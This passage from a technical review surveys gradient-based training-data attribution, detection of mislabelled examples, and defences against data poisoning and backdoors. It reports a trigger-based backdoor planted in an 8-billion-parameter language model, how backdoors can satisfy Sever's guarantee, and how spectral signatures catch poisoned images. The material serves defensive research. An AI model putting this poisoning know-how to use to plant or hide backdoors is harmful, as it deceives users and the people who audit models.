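TRAK treats the network near its trained parameters as a logistic regression. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) take the gradient of the model's log-odds for each example's label and multiply it by a random matrix, which shortens it from d entries to k. Training example i's score for a test example is φ_testᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), combined over several models, where φ is the shortened gradient, ΦᵀΦ is the sum of φφᵀ over the training examples, and pᵢ is the model's probability for example i's label. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this shortening shrinks an example's score on itself by a factor of order k/d, while scores between unrelated examples shrink less. If k is too small, TRAK may no longer separate influential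 examples from irrelevant ones.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which scores training examples without using curvature. It follows the test loss through training and credits each example with the changes that occur when the optimiser uses it. A step on example i lowers the test loss by about η gᵢ · g_test, so the score is the sum of these products over saved checkpoints. On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. One checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small by the end.

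### Self-influence as a distance

A training example's self-influence, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, is its influence score when it is also the test example. Divided by m, it estimates how much the loss on the example would rise if the model were trained without it. Pruthi and colleagues use self-influence to search for wrong labels, since a model usually learns a wrong label only from the example that carries it. A model also usually learns the correct label of a rare example only from that example.

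Without a curvature correction, self-influence is simply the squared gradient norm, ‖gᵢ‖². If the gradient covariance C stands in for H, it becomes gᵢᵀC⁻¹gᵢ. The mean gradient ḡ is zero at a stationary point, so this equals

(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (gᵢ − ḡ)

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean gradient. It counts distance in standard deviations along each main direction of the spread, and multiplying by C⁻¹ in this way is a form of whitening.

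Suppose gradients have a mean of zero and a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, with no correlation. The gradient (2, 0) is longer than (0, 1.5), but it lies one standard deviation from the mean, while (0, 1.5) lies three.

| Score | Gradient (2, 0) | Gradient (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 4 | 2.25 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 9 |
| Same with damping λ = 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
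| Same with damping λ = 10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Heavy damping restores the ranking by squared norm, in this example once λ exceeds about 4.6. The choice of λ can therefore determine which example ranks first, even though damping looks like a numerical safeguard.

Whitening can also change whether two examples conflict. The gradients (2, −0.5) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1.5, so a plain gradient step on either example helps the other. Their whitened product is 2/4 − 0.5/0.25 = −1.5, so giving one example more weight and fully re-optimising with this curvature would harm the other.

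The Mahalanobis score ranks examples against each other but can't measure how much conflict a dataset contains, because its average always equals the number of dimensions. In the nine-to-one vote, the dissenting vote scores 0.81/0.09 = 9 and each majority vote scores 1/9, so the average is 1. If the votes split evenly, every vote scores 1, even though disagreement is at its greatest. More generally, if a share f of the examples has one value along some direction and the rest share another value, each example in the first group scores (1 − f)/f along that direction, regardless of the length of its gradient. That score is 99 for a group of 1%, 9 for 10%, and 1 for half of the data. A large group of consistently wrong labels is therefore hard to detect, because it increases the variance that the score divides by.

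When there are more parameters than examples, C has no inverse. The standard substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives every example the same score of m − 1 if the gradients' only linear dependence is that they sum to zero. Besides saving memory, projection or damping may therefore be necessary for the score to rank examples at all.

C is also a poor substitute for H when the information matrix equality fails. In the image networks that Zhang and colleagues measured, using C would downweight the most curved directions too much relative to the others.

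### Covariance of losses in place of the Hessian

Some methods avoid both matrices by perturbing the model many times. If the parameters shift by a random Δ, the loss on example i changes by about gᵢ · Δ. Across many shifts, the covariance of the losses on examples i and j is therefore

gᵢᵀ Cov(Δ) gⱼ

If Cov(Δ) is proportional to H⁻¹, the losses alone reveal the influence, up to a constant.

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) creates the shifts by fine-tuning copies of the trained model. For each copy, it draws a random subset of the training data, pushes the parameters in a random positive or negative direction along each example's gradient, and lets the loss's curvature pull them back. It then computes the covariances between examples' losses across the copies. The pushes have a covariance proportional to C, so the resulting shifts have a covariance proportional to H⁻¹CH⁻¹. This reduces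 to H⁻¹ only if C equals H, so the method estimates classical influence only to the extent that the information matrix equality holds.

Pan and colleagues' method still predicts the results of retraining well. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues, who retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and correlate its actual outputs with the summed scores of the examples in each subset. On small photographs, Pan and colleagues' method matched or exceeded EK-FAC and did better than TRAK. Because the method needs only losses, they also applied a variant to OpenAI's GPT models without access to gradients, but they offer only case studies for those models.

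*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2026) samples models from a probability distribution around the trained one. Each sampling step follows the gradient of a small batch, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values with strength γ. Under this distribution, the rate at which the expected test loss changes with the weight on example i is exactly −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_test), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and ℓ_test is the test loss. When the distribution is close to Gaussian, its covariance is (H + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the leading term of −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_test) is the damped influence function. The remaining terms reflect the shape of the loss beyond its curvature.

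In retraining tests on small photographs, this sampling method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, and both beat TRAK and plain gradient products. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image models, but the sampling method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models in a runtime comparison with 400 training sequences and 18 queries.

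In both methods, an example's self-influence is the variance of its loss across perturbed models. This variance also depends on the other examples, because they help determine which perturbations occur.

### Scores with and without a target

Gradient norm, self-influence and Mahalanobis distance need no test example, so they can identify unusual training examples even when nobody knows what might be wrong with the model. However, they cannot show whether an unusual example is harmful. Influence on a chosen behaviour has a sign, so it can separate helpful examples from harmful ones if the analyst can specify the behaviour.

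To assess general quality, researchers average the influence over a reference set, as *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes. The training set cannot serve as this reference because its mean gradient ḡ is zero at a minimum of the training loss, which makes the average influence, −ḡᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, zero for every example. The reference set must therefore come from other data, with labels more trustworthy than those under investigation.

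A backdoor experiment shows how specific a target may need to be. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They measured how well each method detected those 500 examples by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.1 for random guessing here and 1 for a perfect ranking. Gradient norm, which uses no target, scored 0.115. TracIn scored 0.872 when its target was the model's score for the wrong answer on triggered questions, but only 0.481 when the target was the loss on the whole response. With other combinations of question and answer as the target, no choice of measure exceeded 0.309. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot construct the target that scored 0.872.

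Even a well-chosen test example contains more than the behaviour of interest. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical rule or fact, then checked whether influence scores recovered those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the rule or fact. To isolate the rule or fact, they also ranked examples by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and their influence on the same sentence with "herself".

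### Which change does a score estimate?

Li and colleagues argue that influence scores often disagree because they estimate different things. A complete definition of influence must specify the behaviour, the change to the training example, and how the model responds to that change, which could be through one gradient step or full retraining. To separate the effects of these choices from approximation error, they used a logistic regression on images of clothing, for which they could compute each version precisely. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

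| What changes | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss or score for the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the example | removal or slight extra weight | 0.980 |
| Change to the example | removal or large extra weight | 0.771 |
| Model's response | one gradient step or five | 0.957 |
| Model's response | one gradient step or inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

The last row compares influence rankings without and with the curvature correction, and the two are almost unrelated. A small image network gave a similar value, 0.058. The rankings agree more at the extremes than overall. For the logistic regression, the top 5% of the two lists shared 38% of their examples, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

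A short calculation explains the gap. Suppose that the curvature along some direction is fixed at h and that every step pushes the parameters by ηg because of one example. Each later step shrinks earlier pushes by a factor of 1 − ηh, so over a long run the total is

ηg (1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = g/h

The first few steps add up to a multiple of the gradient, but after many steps the result is the gradient divided by the curvature. TracIn adds up an example's effects at each step without accounting for how later training weakens them.

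In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks, without requiring the loss to be convex. They differentiate the final parameters through every step of training and show that the derivative approaches the influence function plus a part along flat directions, if training converges to a minimum and several technical conditions hold. They also point out that training on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. Influence functions are therefore better at predicting how the distribution of possible models shifts than at predicting the outcome of a single rerun.

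The choice of behaviour also affects how well influence scores find wrong labels. Li and colleagues tested this on a photograph dataset with 20% of its labels wrong, using 5,000 trusted images as the reference. Replacing the loss on the trusted images with the score for their correct class raised TracIn's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.349 to 0.602, but lowered that of an inverse-Hessian method from 0.535 to 0.421. The loss gradient contains the factor p − y, which is close to zero on trusted images that the model already classifies well. This may help explain TracIn's improvement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same change made the inverse-Hessian method worse.

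### Errors along the training path

Methods that follow the training path can also be wrong because they assume the wrong optimiser. Many of their formulas describe plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and divides each parameter's update by the root of its recent average squared gradient. This division partially whitens the gradients. With one example per batch and no momentum, AdamW would divide the updates along the two axes in the earlier example by 2 and 0.5. The self-influence scores would then be 2 and 4.5, between the squared norms of 4 and 2.25 and the Mahalanobis scores of 1 and 9.

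Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula that accounts for AdamW and compared it with the one for plain gradient descent. They measured the true effects by leaving one example out of one training step, finishing the run, and recording the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true effects for some of their AdamW-trained models.

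| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but at high learning rates even the corrected scores were poor. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as a linear function of the small change that the missing example causes. Larger steps make this approximation worse, and the errors accumulate until the end of training, so scores for examples seen early in training are the least reliable.

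Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate this error for each example without retraining. In two small image networks, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so an analyst could use them to discard the least reliable scores.

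## Can gradients find wrong labels?

A wrong label is easiest to find midway through training, when the network has learned the general pattern and the label contradicts it. The example's gradient is then large and opposes the gradients of similar examples with correct labels. If training continues until the network has memorised the wrong label, the gradient almost vanishes, and most scores become much less effective at finding the error. A method published in November 2026 still finds many wrong labels at that point by using how each gradient is distributed over the network's parameters.

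### How the gradient of a wrong label grows and fades

For example, a network that classifies images as cat, dog or horse might be trained on two similar photographs of cats, one labeled "cat" and the other "dog". The gradient with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, and the table gives its length for each photograph at three stages of training.

| Stage | Cat with label "cat" | Cat with label "dog" |
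|---|---|---|
| Start: all classes equally likely | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pattern learned: both images 90% cat, 5% dog, 5% horse | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| Both labels fitted: 99% for the given label | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the middle row, the wrong label's gradient is almost eleven times as long as the correct one's, and the cosine similarity between them is −0.84. In the last row, the two gradients have the same length.

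*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that even a linear classifier learns from the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later. The classifier separates two clusters of points, some of whose labels have been replaced at random, in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. At first, the difference between prediction and label is about the same size for every example, so the mean gradient follows the correctly labelled majority. As the classifier improves, this difference shrinks for correct labels and grows for wrong ones, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them. When Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of photographs, a deep network similarly predicted the true class of many mislabelled images at first and later switched to the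 wrong label.

The loss, the gradient norm and self-influence all depend on the difference between prediction and label, so all three rise and fall with it.

### Clean and mislabelled gradients pull in opposite directions

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues measured this opposition in ResNet-9, a small image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, after changing 10% of the labels to a random wrong class. In each epoch, or pass through the data, they averaged the gradients of the clean and the mislabelled examples separately and compared the two averages layer by layer. The network learned the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30. For most of that time, the cosine similarity between the two averages was below −0.75 in every layer.

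The summed gradient of the mislabelled tenth of the data also had about the same norm as that of the other nine tenths, so the mean mislabelled gradient was about nine times as long as the mean clean one. The two sums largely cancelled, leaving a total gradient with a much smaller norm than either.

Some of this opposition would appear even if every label were right. When the total gradient is zero, splitting the dataset into any two parts, such as a tenth and the remaining nine tenths, gives gradient sums that are equally long and exactly opposite. A strongly negative cosine between the sums is therefore weak evidence of wrong labels unless a random tenth of the examples gives a different result. The size of the sums is more informative, because in a random split the gradients within each part would mostly cancel, leaving a small sum.

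Maini and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them, but someone searching for unknown errors has to compare each example with the others. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024), a survey of detection methods, describes one that computes the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the mean gradient of a batch that excludes it. A low or negative value suggests a wrong label.

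This comparison also can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones at the end of training. At a minimum of the training loss, the other examples' gradients add up to −gᵢ, so every example's gradient has a cosine of −1 with the gradient of the rest of the dataset, whatever its label. If the comparison uses a small batch instead of the whole dataset, the batch's mean gradient is mostly sampling noise.

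Even earlier in training, an unusual example with a correct label can look like an error. George and colleagues point out that when a dataset has only a few examples of some kind, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether an odd one is rare or mislabelled. In their experiments on text and tables, the detectors tended to remove a larger share of minority classes than of majority classes, and those rare examples may be the most important ones for a model to learn from.

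### Variance of Gradients

Agarwal and colleagues compute Variance of Gradients for each image as follows:

1. Save the network at several points in training.
2. At each checkpoint, take the gradient of the score for the image's class with respect to every pixel, and average over the three colours. The result is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the score.
3. For each pixel, measure how much this value varies across the checkpoints.
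4. Average over all pixels to get one number for the image.
5. Subtract the mean of that number for the image's class and divide by the class's standard deviation.

The idea is that the network's response to a difficult image keeps changing during training, while its response to an easy one settles. A wrong label should make an image difficult, because the network has to bend its decision boundary sharply around that one image to fit the label.

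On three photograph datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the test images with the highest scores had the highest error rates when the scores came from checkpoints at the end of training. These images often had cluttered backgrounds or showed the object from an odd angle. With checkpoints from the first three epochs, high-scoring images instead had lower error rates than low-scoring ones, so the meaning of a high score depends on when in training it is measured.

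The paper's evidence on wrong labels is thin. After 20% of the training labels were shuffled and the network was trained until it fitted every label, the mean score of the shuffled examples differed from that of the rest, with a p-value below 0.001. However, with 10,000 shuffled labels and 40,000 others, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough to produce such a p-value. If the scores follow normal distributions, that difference corresponds to an AUC of only 0.51. AUC is the chance that a random wrong label scores higher than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The real difference may have been much larger, but a significance test on so many examples cannot show that the score is useful for finding errors.

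George and colleagues also found a mistake in the experiment that introduced the method. Agarwal and colleagues had trained a small network on two clusters of points and reported that the points nearest the boundary scored highest. But that network had no nonlinear step, so its class score was a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weights, which at any checkpoint are the same for every point. All points therefore get the same score, and the method cannot rank them. The photograph experiments do not have this problem, because their networks are nonlinear.

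For linear models, George and colleagues replaced the class score with the predicted probability p. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the input x is then p(1 − p)w, where w is the vector of weights, so it varies with x. They found this version useful for detecting mislabelled examples. However, switching an example's label only reverses the sign of its gradient at every checkpoint, which leaves the variance unchanged. In a two-class linear model, the label can therefore affect the variance-based score only through its influence on training, or through class normalisation if the analyst applies it.

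### A pattern that does not depend on confidence

A network that has memorised its wrong labels predicts them confidently, and an auditor may have only that final network and its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, designed a method for this situation, the label-swap audit. It discards the length of each gradient and keeps what they call its allocation:

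qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁

Let gᵢ(y) be the gradient of example i when its label is y. Its allocation is |gᵢ(y)| / ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁, where |gᵢ(y)| replaces every entry by its absolute value and ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁ is the sum of those absolute values. The gradients (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.006, −0.003, 0.001) both have the allocation (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The allocation shows which parameters the example would change most, but not the size or direction of those changes.

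A short proof shows that the network's confidence in the label cancels. Let f_c be the score for class c and p_c its predicted probability. The gradient of the loss has the coefficient p_y − 1 on the gradient of the labelled class's score, and p_c on that of every other class. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_y, so we can take out this factor:

gᵢ(y) = −(1 − p_y) [∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c], where r_c = p_c / (1 − p_y)

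The sum runs over the classes other than y, and r_c is class c's share of the remaining probability. Dividing by ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁ removes the factor 1 − p_y. If the network's confidence in a wrong label rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and the bracketed term stays the same, the gradient becomes 500 times shorter but the allocation does not change.

In practice the bracket changes, because training alters the scores' gradients and the shares r_c. The proof therefore shows that high confidence cannot mask a wrong label in the allocation, but only experiments can show whether the bracket still distinguishes wrong labels from right ones.

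There is some reason to expect that gradients can reveal wrong labels. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs, which reflect what the image shows, with the error signals at its output, which depend on the label. A cat labelled "dog" has the inputs of a cat and the error signals of a dog, so its gradient should differ from those of correctly labelled cats and dogs. Changing its label to "cat" should make its gradient resemble those of the other cats.

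### The relabelling test

Li and colleagues turn this expectation into a test:

1. Compute every example's allocation under its given label, and average the allocations within each labelled class.
2. For each example, find the other class whose mean allocation is most similar to its own by cosine similarity.
3. Compute the example's margin, which is its similarity to the mean of its labelled class minus its similarity to that other class. Leave the example itself out of its class mean.
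4. Relabel the example as the other class, compute a new gradient and allocation, and find the margin under the new label.
5. Flag the example if the new label has the larger margin.

Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog". Its similarity is 0.70 to the dog mean and 0.72 to the cat mean, a margin of −0.02. With the label changed to "cat", its similarity is 0.85 to the cat mean and 0.66 to the dog mean, a margin of 0.19. Because the margin is larger with the new label, the audit flags the image and lists "cat" as the correction. The method needs no threshold because it compares two margins of the same example. The share of flagged examples estimates the share of labels that are wrong.

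With only two classes, relabelling an example doesn't change its allocation, because the gradient is (p − y)∇s and both labels give |∇s|/‖∇s‖₁. The test then only checks whether this allocation is closer to those of examples with the other label.

### Results after memorisation

Li and colleagues tested the audit on 11 sets of noisy image labels with two networks each, for a total of 22 settings. They had added random errors to some labels, and others came from human annotators or web searches. They trained the networks for 40 epochs in most settings, well past the point of best test accuracy, and then audited 5,000 training images.

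The main test used the noisiest set of labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by ordinary annotators. In this set, 40% of the labels are wrong, and the networks had fitted 99–100% of those. The allocation margin under the given label had an AUC of 0.94–0.96 for detecting wrong labels, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss, the gradient norm and self-influence. Adding the relabelling step raised the AUC slightly, to 0.954 for one network and 0.965 for the other.

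The table shows results for one of the networks, a small vision transformer. The last column is TracIn, here the sum of each example's self-influence over five checkpoints.

| Labels | Share wrong | Label swap | Loss | Gradient norm | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, least noisy | 9% | 0.958 | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 40% | 0.965 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 60% | 0.995 | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
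| CIFAR-100N, 100 classes | 40% | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator per image | 5% | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.962 |
| Food photographs from web searches | 18% | 0.876 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.854 |

In all 22 settings, label swap had the highest AUC of the scores that use only the final network. Its mean AUC was 0.949 and TracIn's was 0.935, but the difference was not statistically significant.

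The audit was much weaker on text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks with 38–40% wrong labels, in nine settings. Label swap again had the highest AUC of the final-model scores in every setting, but its mean was only 0.723. The other final-model scores averaged 0.53–0.58, and TracIn averaged 0.760. Label swap's mean was 0.68 over the four two-class settings and 0.76 over the five with three or four classes. This difference is expected if relabelling adds nothing with two classes, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

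### Counting errors and removing them

On CIFAR-100N and the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the audit flagged 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of its flags were correct. With the same networks, flagging examples whose label differed from the network's prediction found at most 1% of the wrong labels, because the networks had learned to predict them.

Precision P is the share of flags that are correct, and recall R is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags. If a share ρ of all labels is wrong, then the share of flagged examples is

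ρR/P

In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, 39.4% of the labels were wrong (ρ). With the vision transformer, the audit caught 71.6% of these (R), and 97.3% of the images it flagged were in fact mislabelled (P), so it flagged 28.9% of all images. Li and colleagues call this flagged share a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. After 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, the flagged share was 54–96% of the true share of wrong labels for this network, and on correctly labelled training sets the audit flagged at most 1% of the examples.

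The share of labels flagged is a lower bound on the share that are wrong only if recall is lower than precision, which the method does not guarantee. In a test with photographs of 1,000 species and 40% random label errors, recall was 0.974 and precision 0.916, so the audit flagged 42.5% of the labels, more than were wrong. On the web-search food photographs, about a quarter of the flags were wrong. A buyer who uses the flagged share to reject a dataset would therefore need to check some of the flags by hand.

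On text, the estimate was often far too low to be useful. In one set of news articles, 37% had wrong labels, but the audit for RoBERTa, one of the language models, flagged only about 1% of the articles.

Removing the flagged images and retraining from the same starting point raised test accuracy in all 22 image settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with 60% random errors, where the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, it rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points in every setting, so the gains came from the choice of images. Across the 11 label sets, the vision transformer's mean accuracy was 90.2% after removing the flagged images, compared with 85.8% after removing the same number of images with the highest loss.

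### Confusable classes and contested images

The audit finds obvious errors more reliably than subtle ones. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong human labels confuse two classes in the same broader group, such as two kinds of tree. The vision transformer's audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the rest. In the test with 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a random species but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one.

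Similarity between classes is only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to another class in the same group, the audit found 64% of these artificial errors, more than twice the share it found of human errors within groups. A likely reason is that the artificial errors fell on random images, while people mislabel images that are hard to tell apart.

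CIFAR-10H gives more direct evidence, because about 51 people labelled each of its images. Li and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen annotator's label for each image and counted it as wrong if it differed from the official class. Most of the wrong labels (62%) were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the official class. The vision transformer's audit found 11–18% of the wrong labels on those images and 39% on the rest.

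Whether these omissions are failures depends on the audit's purpose. If a fifth of careful people see a blurred photograph as a dog, the label "dog" may fairly describe how the image looks, even if the official class is "cat". An audit that leaves such labels alone preserves more legitimate disagreement but doesn't reveal it.

Grouping examples by who supplied them can help when errors are too subtle to find one at a time. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) scores each example by how far its gradient lies from its nearest neighbours' gradients. In simulations where these scores did not reliably identify corrupted examples, weighting whole contributors improved results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as weighting single examples. Grouping works if bad labels are concentrated among a few contributors.

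### Does direction carry the lasting signal?

Gradient length fades with memorisation, which suggests that direction carries the lasting signal. Li and colleagues changed one part of the audit at a time, which showed more specifically where the signal comes from. The values below are for the vision transformer on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, after memorisation.

| What the score uses | AUC |
|---|---|
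| Gradient norm only | 0.748 |
| Gradients with their signs, normalised | 0.765 |
| Absolute values, not normalised | 0.784 |
| Absolute values, normalised | 0.965 |
| The same, from the last block of layers only | 0.919 |
| The same, from the final classification layer only | 0.618 |

The signed gradient contains the full direction, yet it does little better than the norm. This may be because images of the same class change the same parameters in opposite directions, so their signed gradients cancel in the class mean while their absolute values add up.

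Normalisation matters because it stops the few examples with the longest gradients from dominating each class mean, so every example counts about equally. It can affect the result only through these means, since cosine similarity already ignores the length of the example's own gradient.

The signal also depends on which layer the gradients come from. Li and colleagues attribute the final layer's poor result to training, which changes the last features more than the earlier ones as it fits the wrong labels. The earlier layers' inputs may therefore hold much of the information by themselves. Applying the same margin to those inputs alone would show how much the gradients add.

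Total variance has the same weakness as gradient length, because it equals the average squared length once the mean gradient is zero. Dividing by total variance does not necessarily help, since the effective rank that Bathula and Joshi measured also fell after memorisation.

An auditor with access to an early checkpoint can more simply use the loss alone. After two epochs, before the vision transformer had fitted most of the wrong labels, the loss had an AUC of 0.980 on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 0.965 for the label-swap audit on the final network.

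## Can gradients find poisoned examples?

Random labelling errors push a model in many directions and partly cancel each other. An attacker's examples all serve one purpose, so their gradients tend to share a direction, which increases the spread of gradients along that direction. For simple models, the Sever algorithm uses this extra spread to remove harmful examples, and it provably limits the damage. Researchers have also reported near-perfect detection of backdoors in language models. However, every poisoned answer in those tests ended with the same long string, and nobody checked whether measuring answer length would have worked just as well.

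### Sever: filtering along the direction of greatest spread

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, built their method around an ordinary training procedure, which it runs several times:

1. Fit the model to all the data, good and bad.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ at the fitted parameters and subtract the mean gradient ḡ.
3. Find the unit vector v along which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are gᵢ − ḡ, and also the main direction of the covariance matrix C.
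4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. If the scores add up to less than a set limit, stop. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and remove every example that reaches it.
6. Refit the model to the remaining examples and repeat.

The random cutoff makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. So if poisoned examples account for more than half of the total score, each round removes more poisoned than clean examples on average, even when no single cutoff would separate the two groups.

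This works because the mean gradient is zero at the fitted parameters. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their mean gradient is b. The clean examples must then have a mean gradient of −εb/(1 − ε), and the larger this is, the further the fit is from what the clean data alone would give. A few poisoned examples can do much damage only if b is large, and a large shared gradient produces a lot of variance along its direction.

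Gradient length alone can miss poisoned examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues' spam experiment used a model with 5,116 parameters. If clean gradients in such a model had a variance of 1 in every direction, a typical one would have a length of about √5,116, or 72, so a poisoned gradient of that length would look normal. But if 1% of the examples had poisoned gradients of that length, all pointing the same way, they would raise the variance along that direction from 1 to about 52.

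### What Sever guarantees

Sever's guarantee assumes two things about the clean examples at every parameter setting the model could reach. Their gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their mean gradient is within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss, which is the average loss over the whole population of clean data. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters where the slope of the true loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the training procedure's own error.

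This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, d. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate only a poisoned share of about 1/√d. The bound also covers neural networks, but a small slope implies a low loss only if the loss is convex and so has no poor local minima.

Large networks are unlikely to meet the assumptions. The paper's proof that the second assumption holds requires the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, but large networks usually have far more parameters than examples. The first assumption is also doubtful, since the paper notes that real data commonly have a few directions with very large variance. In that case, v may reflect ordinary variation in the clean data, and the filter would remove unusual but correct examples.

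### Spam and drug design

In practice, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random cutoff with a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round. They tested it on a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails, using 96 versions of a known poisoning attack. With 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for the other defences and 3% for a classifier trained without poison.

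One of those other defences removed the examples whose gradients were furthest from the mean gradient. It differs from Sever only in using the whole distance from the mean instead of the projection on v, so most of Sever's benefit came from choosing the right direction.

With 3% poison, Sever's error rose to as much as 13.5%. Some of the poisoned emails fitted the first model well, and the loss used here gives such examples a gradient of zero, so the filter could not detect them. Memorised wrong labels are hard to find for the same reason. Here, though, these emails no longer fitted after Sever removed other poisoned emails and refitted the model, so their scores rose. A third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less on the six attacks that had caused the problem.

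In the drug-design experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a linear regression with 410 features to predict how active a compound is. They added outliers designed to defeat the defences other than Sever. With 10% outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42 for Sever and 1.51–2.33 for the alternatives, compared with 1.23 for clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filtering because they mainly removed good examples, which gave the outliers more weight. When the researchers tuned the outliers against Sever instead, its error stayed fairly small.

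Both attacks were meant to make the model worse at its ordinary task, but a backdoor is not. A backdoored model's loss on clean data can be as low as that of a model without a backdoor, so it can satisfy Sever's guarantee.

### Spectral signatures in hidden representations

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that robust training methods of this kind did not reliably detect the poisoned images in backdoored image data. The same calculation worked when they applied it to the network's hidden representations, the vectors of activity an image produces in a late layer.

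They train the network on all the data and collect its representations of every image with a given label. They centre these vectors, find their top singular vector, and score each image by its squared projection, as in steps 2 to 4 of Sever. Then they remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the maximum number of poisoned images they expect, and retrain the network from scratch.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 images from another class to the 5,000 training images of one class. Each added image had a small coloured mark and the wrong label. Before filtering, the networks assigned 74–99.9% of marked test images to the attacker's chosen class. After one round of filtering and retraining, across eight attacks at both poison levels, this rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data. The backdoor failed even in the worst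 case, where the filter left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the training set.

Representations probably work where gradients did not because a network that has learned the backdoor predicts the poisoned labels confidently, so the gradients of the poisoned examples almost vanish, like those of memorised wrong labels. The representations don't shrink in this way, and training may even strengthen their response to the mark, because the mark predicts the label so well. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect in raw pixels, which training does not alter.

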